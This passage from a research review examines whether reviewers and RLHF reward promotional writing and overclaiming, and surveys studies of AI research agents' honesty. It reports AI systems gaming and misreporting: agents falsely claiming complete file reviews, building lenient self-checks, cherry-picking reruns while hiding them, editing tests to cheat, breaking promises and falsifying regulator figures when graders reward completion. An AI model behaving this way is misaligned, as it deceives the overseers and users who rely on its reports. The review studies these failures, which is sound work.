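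Funded projects with more promotional applications later published in journals with higher impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's articles on average. The average impact factor was 6.9 for projects whose applications had 1% promotional words and 8.6 for those with 2%. But editors and reviewers at prestigious journals may respond to promotion too, so this difference could reflect either better research or more promotional writing. Counting citations of the papers themselves would only partly solve the problem, because bolder abstracts at ICLR also attracted more citations.

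To look for a mechanism, Peng and colleagues replaced the promotional words in each application with randomly chosen neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique" or "different" for "revolutionary", and repeated this 100 times. They then rated how positive each version sounded using SciBERT, a language model they had trained on about 1,000 sentences labelled by three people, who agreed with each other on roughly two thirds to three quarters of them. Replacing all the promotional words made the text significantly less positive in more than 88% of the NSF applications and 92% of the NIH ones.

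This is weak evidence about how reviewers respond to promotional writing. The words are on the list because they sound more favourable than their neutral alternatives, so any reasonable measure of positive tone should fall when they are removed. No reviewer read the altered applications, and Kellogg Insight acknowledges that nobody knows how reviewers would have reacted. When the researchers used both positive tone and promotional words to predict funding, only the promotional words remained significant, so the positive tone that SciBERT measured does not seem to explain the link between promotion and funding.

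Some evidence from another funder points towards the more worrying reading. *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, by Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, examines proposals to the Gates Foundation, whose reviewers did not know who the applicants were. According to *Do I write like a girl?*, FHI 360's commentary on the study, there were 6,794 proposals, and "broad" words were associated with higher scores and "narrow" words with lower ones. The wording that predicted higher scores did not predict more innovative work afterwards. Broad words are not the same as promotional words, but the study suggests that reviewers can favour a style that does not predict later success.

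Reviewers' preferences also vary between institutions. *Gender Differences in Scientific Communication and Their Impact on Grant Funding Decisions* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2022) compared applications to the Gates Foundation and the NIH from the same pool of researchers, and found that the same features of the writing had very different relationships with funding at the two institutions.

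Patent examiners appear to penalise promotional language. Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026) analysed 2.7 million US patent applications in *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*. Applications in the least promotional fifth succeeded 5.5 percentage points more often than otherwise similar ones in the most promotional fifth. The penalty shrank as examiners gained experience, and the most experienced fifth of examiners slightly favoured promotional applications.

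Zhao and colleagues also found that promotional applications were slightly more novel, and they argue that examiners may be screening out the most promising inventions. But an extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with a rise of only 0.37 percentile points in novelty. In the *Nature Communications* papers, the correlation between promotion and measured novelty was between 0.02 and 0.05. Promotion may carry some information about novelty, but too little for a reviewer to rely on.

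### An experiment to separate the two readings

A good experiment would start with proposals whose quality the researchers already know from something other than ordinary review, for instance because they planted serious flaws in half of them. They would write a plain and a promotional version of each proposal, with the same facts in both, and randomly assign reviewers to read one or the other.

*Writing Matters*, by Feld, Lines and Ross, used a similar design to study clarity. Each of 30 economists judged five papers by PhD students in their original form and five different papers after language editing. The economists rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations better and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference, according to results quoted in a 2022 post, also titled *Writing Matters*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Presentation can evidently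 influence expert judgment, but the study tested clear writing rather than promotional writing.

For promotion, researchers could fit the reviewers' scores to

score = a + b × quality + c × promotion + d × (quality × promotion)

where promotion is 1 for the promotional version and 0 for the plain one, and quality is measured relative to the average proposal. The coefficient c is the boost that promotion gives to an average proposal, and d shows whether better proposals gain more. Suppose promotion raises weak proposals from 4 to 5 and strong ones from 6 to 7. Then d is zero, and the reviewers have been generous to everyone without becoming any better at telling good proposals from bad. If only the strong proposals gain, d is positive and promotion has helped reviewers to see merit.

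This experiment would not test one version of the benign reading, which is that promotion is informative because applicants with better ideas choose to use more of it. Random assignment removes that choice. To test this version, researchers would need to compare the wording of ordinary applications with a measure of quality that promotion cannot influence.

The promotional versions would also have to keep every hedge and limit on scope, since otherwise the experiment would mix promotion with overclaiming. A third version that makes broader claims than the evidence supports would be worth adding. The grant studies and the *Nature Communications* study did not check claims against evidence. Qiu and colleagues had a model rate overclaiming in the ICLR papers, but the ratings hardly varied. These studies therefore provide very little evidence about whether reviewers reward overclaiming.

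Promotional grant applications succeeded somewhat more often at one Danish foundation and one or two American universities, but nobody has shown that adding promotional words would improve an applicant's chances. It is doubtful that reviewers reward promotional writing in papers, because the only positive result is faint and comes from papers that had already succeeded. There is causal evidence for readers of abstracts, but it concerns spin, and the effect was small and may have depended on hiding the main result.

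## How training on human feedback can favour overclaiming

It is unclear how much human reviewers reward bold writing, but a language model's writing depends much more directly on what its judges like. In RLHF, developers adjust a model so that its answers score highly, so a slight preference among the people who compare answers can become a strong tendency in the model. Training could therefore favour overclaiming, although some steps in this argument have much better evidence than others.

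### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The reward model gives each answer y a score, r(y). Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 0.5 gives 62%. This is the Bradley–Terry model that Qiu and colleagues used to rank abstracts. Here, r is the logarithm of an answer's strength.

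Developers fit the reward model by minimising the pairwise loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.47 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.5 higher than the rejected one, and 0.97 if it scores it 0.5 lower. The formula doesn't take into account whether either answer is true. If people choose an unhedged draft over a hedged one 62% of the time, the best-fitting reward model will score the unhedged draft about 0.5 higher, whatever their reasons were.

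The next step is to train the language model. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before this training, and π(y) the probability afterwards. (π stands for probabilities here, not for the strengths of competitors.) Developers look for the π that maximises

average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and it is zero if they have not moved. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this movement. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

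The best possible policy, meaning the best set of probabilities, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write the KL divergence as the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The quantity to maximise then rearranges to β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π*.

Suppose that, before training, a model summarising the invented probe study is equally likely to write that the probe "may detect deception in similar models" or that it "detects deception in language models", and that the unhedged draft scores 0.5 higher. Training multiplies the odds of the unhedged draft by e^(0.5/β). At β = 0.5, the odds become about 2.7 to 1, so the model writes the unhedged draft 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, they become about 148 to 1, and the model writes it more than 99% of the time.

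Only 62% of people preferred the unhedged draft in this example, but with a small β the trained model almost always writes it. The result also depends on how often the original model hedged. If it hedged 90% of the time, the trained model would write the unhedged draft 23% of the time at β = 0.5 and 94% at β = 0.1.

Real training may stop well short of this optimum. The formula would also favour the hedged draft just as strongly if the reward model scored it 0.5 higher, so whether RLHF favours overclaiming depends on which drafts score higher.

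### Whether people penalise hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets of comparisons for emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" and hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe". They found emphatic phrases slightly less often in the chosen answers (2.72%) than in the rejected ones (2.95%), although they had expected people to favour emphatic answers. Hedges were also rarer in the chosen answers (4.47% against 5.02%). In direct comparisons, people picked hedged text 8% less often than emphatic text and 9% less often than plain text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty.

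The bias toward plain text is small, but RLHF could magnify it. If raters prefer plain text to hedged text in about 54.5% of comparisons, the corresponding gap in reward scores is 0.18. A model that initially wrote plain and hedged text equally often would then write plain text 59% of the time if β, the weight on the KL penalty, were 0.5, and 86% of the time if β were 0.1.

It is less clear that the hedges themselves put people off. Writers tend to hedge when they are unsure, so the hedged answers may have been wrong more often. Zhou and colleagues' own tests make this plausible. When they asked nine language models to express their confidence, 53% of the emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones.

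*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) casts more doubt on the idea that people dislike caution. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses from 21 language models in late 2023. They compared responses to the same prompt, controlling for length, formatting and other features. An increase of one standard deviation in caution phrases raised ratings by only 0.05 points on a 100-point scale. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered ratings by 2.14 points, and greater length raised them by 5.56.

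Some of the dislike of hedging in the older datasets may have been a dislike of refusals. But the two studies measured slightly different things. Chen and colleagues chose their caution phrases to capture safety, not uncertainty about facts, and many of the conversations were about values or controversial topics, where readers may welcome some caution. Together, the studies suggest that people's bias against hedges is slight at most.

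### Whether reward models penalise hedges

The evidence about reward models is much stronger. Zhou and colleagues used a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant to score different ways of answering questions about capital cities. Plain answers averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged answers implies that people would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, but the split in the training data was nearly even. These were very short answers to simple questions, though, so the gap may be much smaller for research writing.

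Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same reward model and four newer ones, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They began each answer with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and changed nothing else, so the hedged answers were no worse in other ways.

Ideally, a direct correct answer would score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. But all five reward models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained on such scores would not be rewarded for admitting doubt, even when it was wrong.

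Fein and colleagues also tested a repair. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct answers, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave them a direction, p, that roughly stands for hedging. They then removed that direction from each new list:

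h_new = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, the repair removes the whole component along p, and the score can no longer depend on it.

The repair worked fairly well. Every reward model now favoured hedged answers to questions it had got wrong, and still favoured direct answers to questions it had got right without any hedges. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

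A second test suggests that developers would have to tune the repair for each reward model. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the confidence level each reward model favoured and whether that model had picked the correct answer. The full repair raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, apparently because it removed useful information along with the bias. A half-strength repair left the second model's correlation almost unchanged.

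The same method did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that the reward models could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. Sycophancy could matter for research, because a scientist who tells an assistant that the new method probably works is making the same kind of suggestion.

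Hedging is only one part of overclaiming, and a reward model could also favour claims that are too broad. Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to testing this. They studied five features of answers, including vagueness, or making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For each question, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that the two versions would differ in little else. Three people judged each pair.

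The four reward models disagreed with the majority of these people on more than half of the vagueness pairs, generally because the models favoured the vague version more often than people did. Most of the vagueness questions were about research on language processing, so the result is relevant to scientific writing. Vague claims are not always overclaims, since "exercise supports health" is vague and true. But a reward for vagueness would favour "detects deception in language models" over a sentence that gives two detection rates and the sample size.

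Some of the disagreement probably comes from reward models exaggerating patterns in their training data. For instance, when just one of two answers in that data used jargon, people chose it only 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

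Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by training the reward models on extra pairs that marked the answer with the unwanted feature as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the problem remained.

### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

A biased reward model does harm only if the language model learns to exploit it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators. One language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

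For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model separately with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors judge answers from two models. Neither kind of training made the answers much more accurate, but both made people approve of them more often.

| Training reward | Wrong outputs people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
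|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot be explained by a change in which ones it got wrong. The evaluators also don't seem to have put less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes for answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version.

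This happened because training made the model's arguments more consistent and its evidence more persuasive. Both models invented evidence, but the original model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In one case the trained model overclaimed by making up economic statistics about open-access publishing to support a wrong conclusion, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

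This is the best evidence that RLHF can make models more misleading without anyone intending it. But Wen and colleagues used small, now very old models of about 7 billion parameters each, and gave evaluators only a few minutes. A reviewer with a week and access to the data might catch many of the same errors. The tasks also had known correct answers, which research papers usually don't have.

In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues used a substitute for human feedback because they had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. They rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, since people who check programs tend to write a few simple tests. The trained model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones, and its code was also more difficult to read.

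When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself in a further experiment, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The misleading answers came from rewarding something that only resembled correctness, so reinforcement learning did not have to produce them.

### Rewards that do not come from people

The scores in the formula for π* don't have to come from human preferences. Developers also train models with automatic graders, such as programs that run tests on code, and a model may learn to pursue whatever such a grader rewards. If so, better data from human raters would solve only part of the problem.

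In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether OpenAI's o3 would behave differently if it held different beliefs about its grader. They used checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, because a capable model might recognise a test if the prompt stated the grader's preferences. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy's documents said the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, so they gave the copies no examples of dishonest behaviour to imitate.

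In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could not finish its coding task without it. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

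The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. This is encouraging because it suggests that graders can get honesty by rewarding it, but worrying because the honesty may disappear when the model thinks nobody is checking.

In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a report to regulators. Falsifying figures is closer to overclaiming than breaking a promise about a tool is. Beliefs about the grader again made little difference to the early checkpoint and a large difference to the late one.

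Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late checkpoint was simply better at absorbing new information, using harmless coding style choices such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or the requirements of a fictional EU law. Its choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. A general improvement in learning from documents would probably have affected those conflicts too.

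Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with automatic tests of code. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. When the grader's supposed preference on one point of style conflicted with someone else's, it shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15. No human raters took part in this training, so human feedback cannot explain the change.

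Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is the main reason models pursue their graders' approval. Their results fit this view, but come from a single o3 run and mostly short coding tasks, with no comparison between training on outcomes and RLHF. The o3 checkpoints also lacked safety training, so the released model may have behaved better. It seems likely that both kinds of training can favour misleading reports, but these experiments don't show which matters more.

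### The hypothesis that models seek apparent success

In an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt hypothesises that AI systems oversell their work because they try to look as if they have done well, sometimes at the expense of doing well. He calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and says it occurs on many kinds of task. He suspects it is a mix of habits that earned high scores in training, mainly because graders could not properly check difficult work, and he does not think it usually involves a deliberate plan.

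Suppose a task has nine easy parts and one hard part. A model that tries the hard part may fail visibly, while a model that skips it and writes a confident summary may get full marks from a hurried grader. If this happens often enough, training will favour skipping the hard part and not mentioning it.

Greenblatt gives the example of asking Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one operation while it waits for another. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its summary, the model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

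Examples like this make the behaviour believable, but they are much weaker evidence about its cause. Greenblatt did not count how often it happened or compare models trained in different ways. Some people told him they saw less overselling from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. He also admits he often cannot tell whether a model is misaligned or just not very good at the task.

Greenblatt leans towards misalignment as the explanation partly because models often identify a flaw as soon as he asks whether there are any issues. In one case, a model built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but they gave away the result of an earlier step. The model showed him a sample without comment and identified the problem only when he asked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question itself suggests that something is wrong. Greenblatt mentions another occasion when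 he asked for a review and the model kept asking where the issue was, although there wasn't one. A model may have missed a flaw the first time and found it only because the question prompted it to look more carefully.

Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, so it may also have learned to finish early because unfinished work scored badly in training. This would explain why it stopped, but not why it claimed to have finished.

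*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an essay that predates Greenblatt's, is more optimistic. It argues that models admit to cheating when asked, and that companies have probably started using the models to monitor themselves, which would explain why cheating has become less common. Greenblatt has seen such admissions too. But a reader of a finished paper usually can't question the model that wrote it, so honesty under questioning doesn't help much if the paper itself is misleading. He also saw more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, though he had moved on to tasks that make cheating more likely.

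Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that, within a year of his essay, the problems he describes will have greatly diminished on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that they will have virtually disappeared. He is less confident that overselling will improve than that models' tendency to stop early will. He expects similar behaviour to persist on work that is very hard to check, such as questions on which experts disagree.

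If the hypothesis is right, how much a model oversells should depend on what it predicts a grader will check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes the related point that fitness-seeking AI systems try to perform well only in ways that someone can check. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving a model the same task with and without a credible warning that someone will compare its report with its logs. A model that oversells only because it is incompetent should do so about as much either way, unless the warning also makes it work more carefully.

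### What a test on research papers would involve

None of these studies tests whether RLHF increases overclaiming in research papers. Fein and colleagues did not examine whether language models pick up the biases of the reward models used to train them. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, but used reading questions and short programs. Højmark and colleagues measured broken promises and falsified figures, and Greenblatt's examples come from everyday work with agents.

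To fill this gap, researchers could give the same finished results to a model before and after RLHF and ask each version to write the paper. If the versions ran their own experiments, the one trained with RLHF might get better results, which would justify stronger claims. People who did not know which version wrote which paper would compare each claim with the results. If RLHF causes overclaiming, the RLHF version should make more claims that go beyond the results, and the number should rise as β falls.

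The researchers could then repeat the training with a reward model that no longer penalises hedges. If that penalty caused the overclaiming, the retrained model should put back qualifications such as "in the two models we tested". If it still leaves out the weaker result, the penalty is not the only cause. Another may be that graders see only the paper and so don't know a result is missing.

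## What AI research agents claim beyond their evidence

Researchers can measure how accurate agents' reports are without knowing how training shaped the agents. An agent's claims in a report cover the work it did, the results it got and what those results mean, and recent studies have found overclaiming in all three. The rates vary a lot with the model, the task and the standard researchers apply.

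### Claims about work done

An agent's claims about the work it did are the easiest to check against an execution record. OverclaimBench, by Smyth and colleagues, tests coding agents on five file-review tasks. The agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release.

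Smyth and colleagues ran each of twelve models 20 times on every task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to hide anything. Each task's files fit within every model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room.

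A single hit in a keyword search can be enough for a file to count as touched. A file also counts if a subagent, a helper to which the main agent delegates part of the job, reads it. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

In 409 of those 774 runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In another 213, it made no such claim but didn't disclose that its review was incomplete, and in the remaining 152 it did disclose this. Counting both the false claims and the omissions, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

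Counting undisclosed gaps as well as false claims changes the ranking of the models. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but left the gap undisclosed in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 always described its coverage, but did so falsely in 59.0% of its incomplete runs. False claims seem worse than silence, since a careful reader might notice when Grok doesn't say it read everything. But most readers probably aren't that careful. GPT-5.6 Luna, which often made false claims and often left gaps undisclosed, misled them in 96.2% of its incomplete runs.

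These figures probably understate the rate of false claims. An agent that touched every file could not fail the test, yet 17.8% of such runs read less than half of the lines.

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each set of files to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, and agents that admitted gaps missed 76.8%. These differences partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks, because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. Agents that admitted gaps did at least let users know to keep looking.

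Delegating more of the reading did not make the reports more honest. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Agents required to use them were more likely to touch every file. But when their reviews were still incomplete, the Claude models misled users more often than before, and the GPT models did so nearly every time in both conditions. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks) that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

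OverclaimBench does not measure how often agents overclaim in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The benchmark also covers only a small part of research. The agents reviewed files, which resembles reading transcripts for signs of deception, but they did not have to design an experiment or interpret its results.

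### Results in agents' papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger part of the research process in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own published or forthcoming papers and set the criteria for a good follow-up. Nine agents attempted each one, producing 135 papers. The agents had the original code and data and no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them for up to five rounds to check and improve their work.

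An AI judge then audited each paper against the agent's code and logs. It used a list of integrity questions, such as whether the paper's numbers traced back to the logs. The agents knew these requirements in advance, but only 21 of the 135 papers passed.

| Agent | Papers that passed the audit (of 15) | Papers with false claims of completed work (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 |
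| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 12 |

The judge found a mismatch between the paper and its code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. Only two papers presented hard-coded results, meaning numbers typed into a program, as if the agent had computed them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in the same benchmark that most unsupported numbers came from the wrong run, metric or experiment, and a minority had no source.

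A paper failed if it missed even one item on the integrity list, which explains some of the failures but not all. If a paper needs to satisfy only 90% of the items, 31 papers from the top three agents in the table pass, but still none from the other six.

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best results, which looks suspicious. It was at least fairly consistent, since when it judged 52 papers four times each, it gave 86.5% of them the same integrity verdict every time. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. That model passed twice as many but ranked the developers' agents in the same order. The ranking therefore seems more trustworthy than the figure of 21, although 30 papers is a small sample.

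Lee and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with the scientists' reviews of some of the papers. The verdicts and reviews agreed completely on whether the papers had achieved their scientific goals. But the researchers did not ask the scientists to audit the code and logs, so this agreement is little evidence that the integrity verdicts are accurate.

Some of the false claims may have begun as mistakes in an agent's checking. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernel functions at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one. The agent built its completion check from the launcher's list instead of the plan, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues inspected the logs of 64 submissions and found some form of lenient self-checking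 in 58.

Other failures in the logs were not overclaims. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that missed several of its targets, it reported the shortfall in its paper, though the scientist would have preferred it to keep working. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, so each had at least one failure that the agent could have disclosed.

### Selective reporting

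Auditing individual numbers may not reveal how an agent chose them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which this mattered. Owen and Bye's organisation, Epoch AI, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Epoch then compared the agents' techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

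Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only improvement within the task's scope.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best score, the practice that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe. The effect can be large. If a useless technique's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs can be expected to score about 1.5 points above the technique's true average. An auditor could trace that score to a particular run without noticing anything wrong.

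The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's did not mention them.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the techniques were. They described the mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect. They barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the reasoning of the models showed that the models had relied on it. Owen and Bye don't consider the write-ups directly untrue, which seems fair, but the descriptions would still mislead readers about what the agents had contributed.

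This was one task with one human paper for comparison, so it can't establish how common selective reporting is, but it shows that two frontier models can report selectively without being told to mislead.

### Conclusions from weak experiments

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gives a more favourable picture of agents' honesty, though not of their judgment. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers and scored one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

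The lower-scoring agent had to find a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was designed for. It tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Unlike most examples of excessive scope, this one generalizes too far from a failure rather than a success. Such a claim can do real damage because other researchers may abandon an approach that nobody has properly tested.

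The agent's own review process had produced much the same objection, that six hand-designed statistics could not show that there was no advantage. Both agents tended to respond to such criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed better experiments. The papers had so many hedges that the reviewers struggled to find the result. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point of obscuring what the agent had done.

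The researchers found no evidence in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to support a more compelling conclusion. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught the problem each time. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result.

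The same model left its reruns out of the report for Epoch. The difference may be because Epoch's agents had a score to beat, whereas these agents had to satisfy reviewers who could accept a negative result. With so few runs, it could also be chance. The human reviewers may have been harsher because they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Harshness is less likely to explain the specific faults they found.

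### Broader claims in summaries and literature reviews

Agents can also overclaim about other people's research, and a paper that overstates earlier work may build on results that don't exist. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that broadened a conclusion by turning a result about a specific group into a general statement ("the treatment helps patients"), changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

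Summaries of abstracts had twice the odds of containing one of these broad conclusions as the abstracts themselves. Some models did much worse. Only 20% of the medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, but 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the figure rose to 80%. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect.

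Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with those written by experts for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio overstates the ratio of probabilities when the outcome is common. If 40% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply about 76% for the models, just under twice as many.

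The comparison with experts included only GPT models and DeepSeek, not Claude, which had done best on the abstracts, so it can't support a general claim that models overgeneralise more than people do. The study also measured departures from the original text without checking whether the broader conclusions were justified. Changing "reduced pain" to "reduces pain" is a fairly minor change, and the evidence sometimes supports it. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates may no longer apply.

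In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested newer systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. They call a claim "smoothed" if it is based on several pieces of evidence and at least partly supported by some of them, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues had a language model extract the main conclusions from each report. For every conclusion, one agent searched the documents the report cited for supporting evidence, and a "skeptic" agent searched the same documents for anything that limited or contradicted the claim. The method then grouped the evidence by topic so that a judge model could compare what the two agents had found on each one. The judge scored each claim from 1, for no smoothing, to 5, for a fundamentally misleading claim.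 The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe.

One report, for example, concluded that generating images from tokens, much as language models generate text, looked more promising than an approach centred on the image generator Stable Diffusion. In a paper it cited, the token-based model Emu3 beat a version of Stable Diffusion in human evaluations but scored lower on an automatic test. A check that only looked for a supporting citation would have passed the claim.

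Singha Roy and colleagues applied the method to seven systems and four sets of questions. These are the results for ResearcherBench, the set with the most reports:

| System | Material or severe smoothing | Severe smoothing only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% of claims | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
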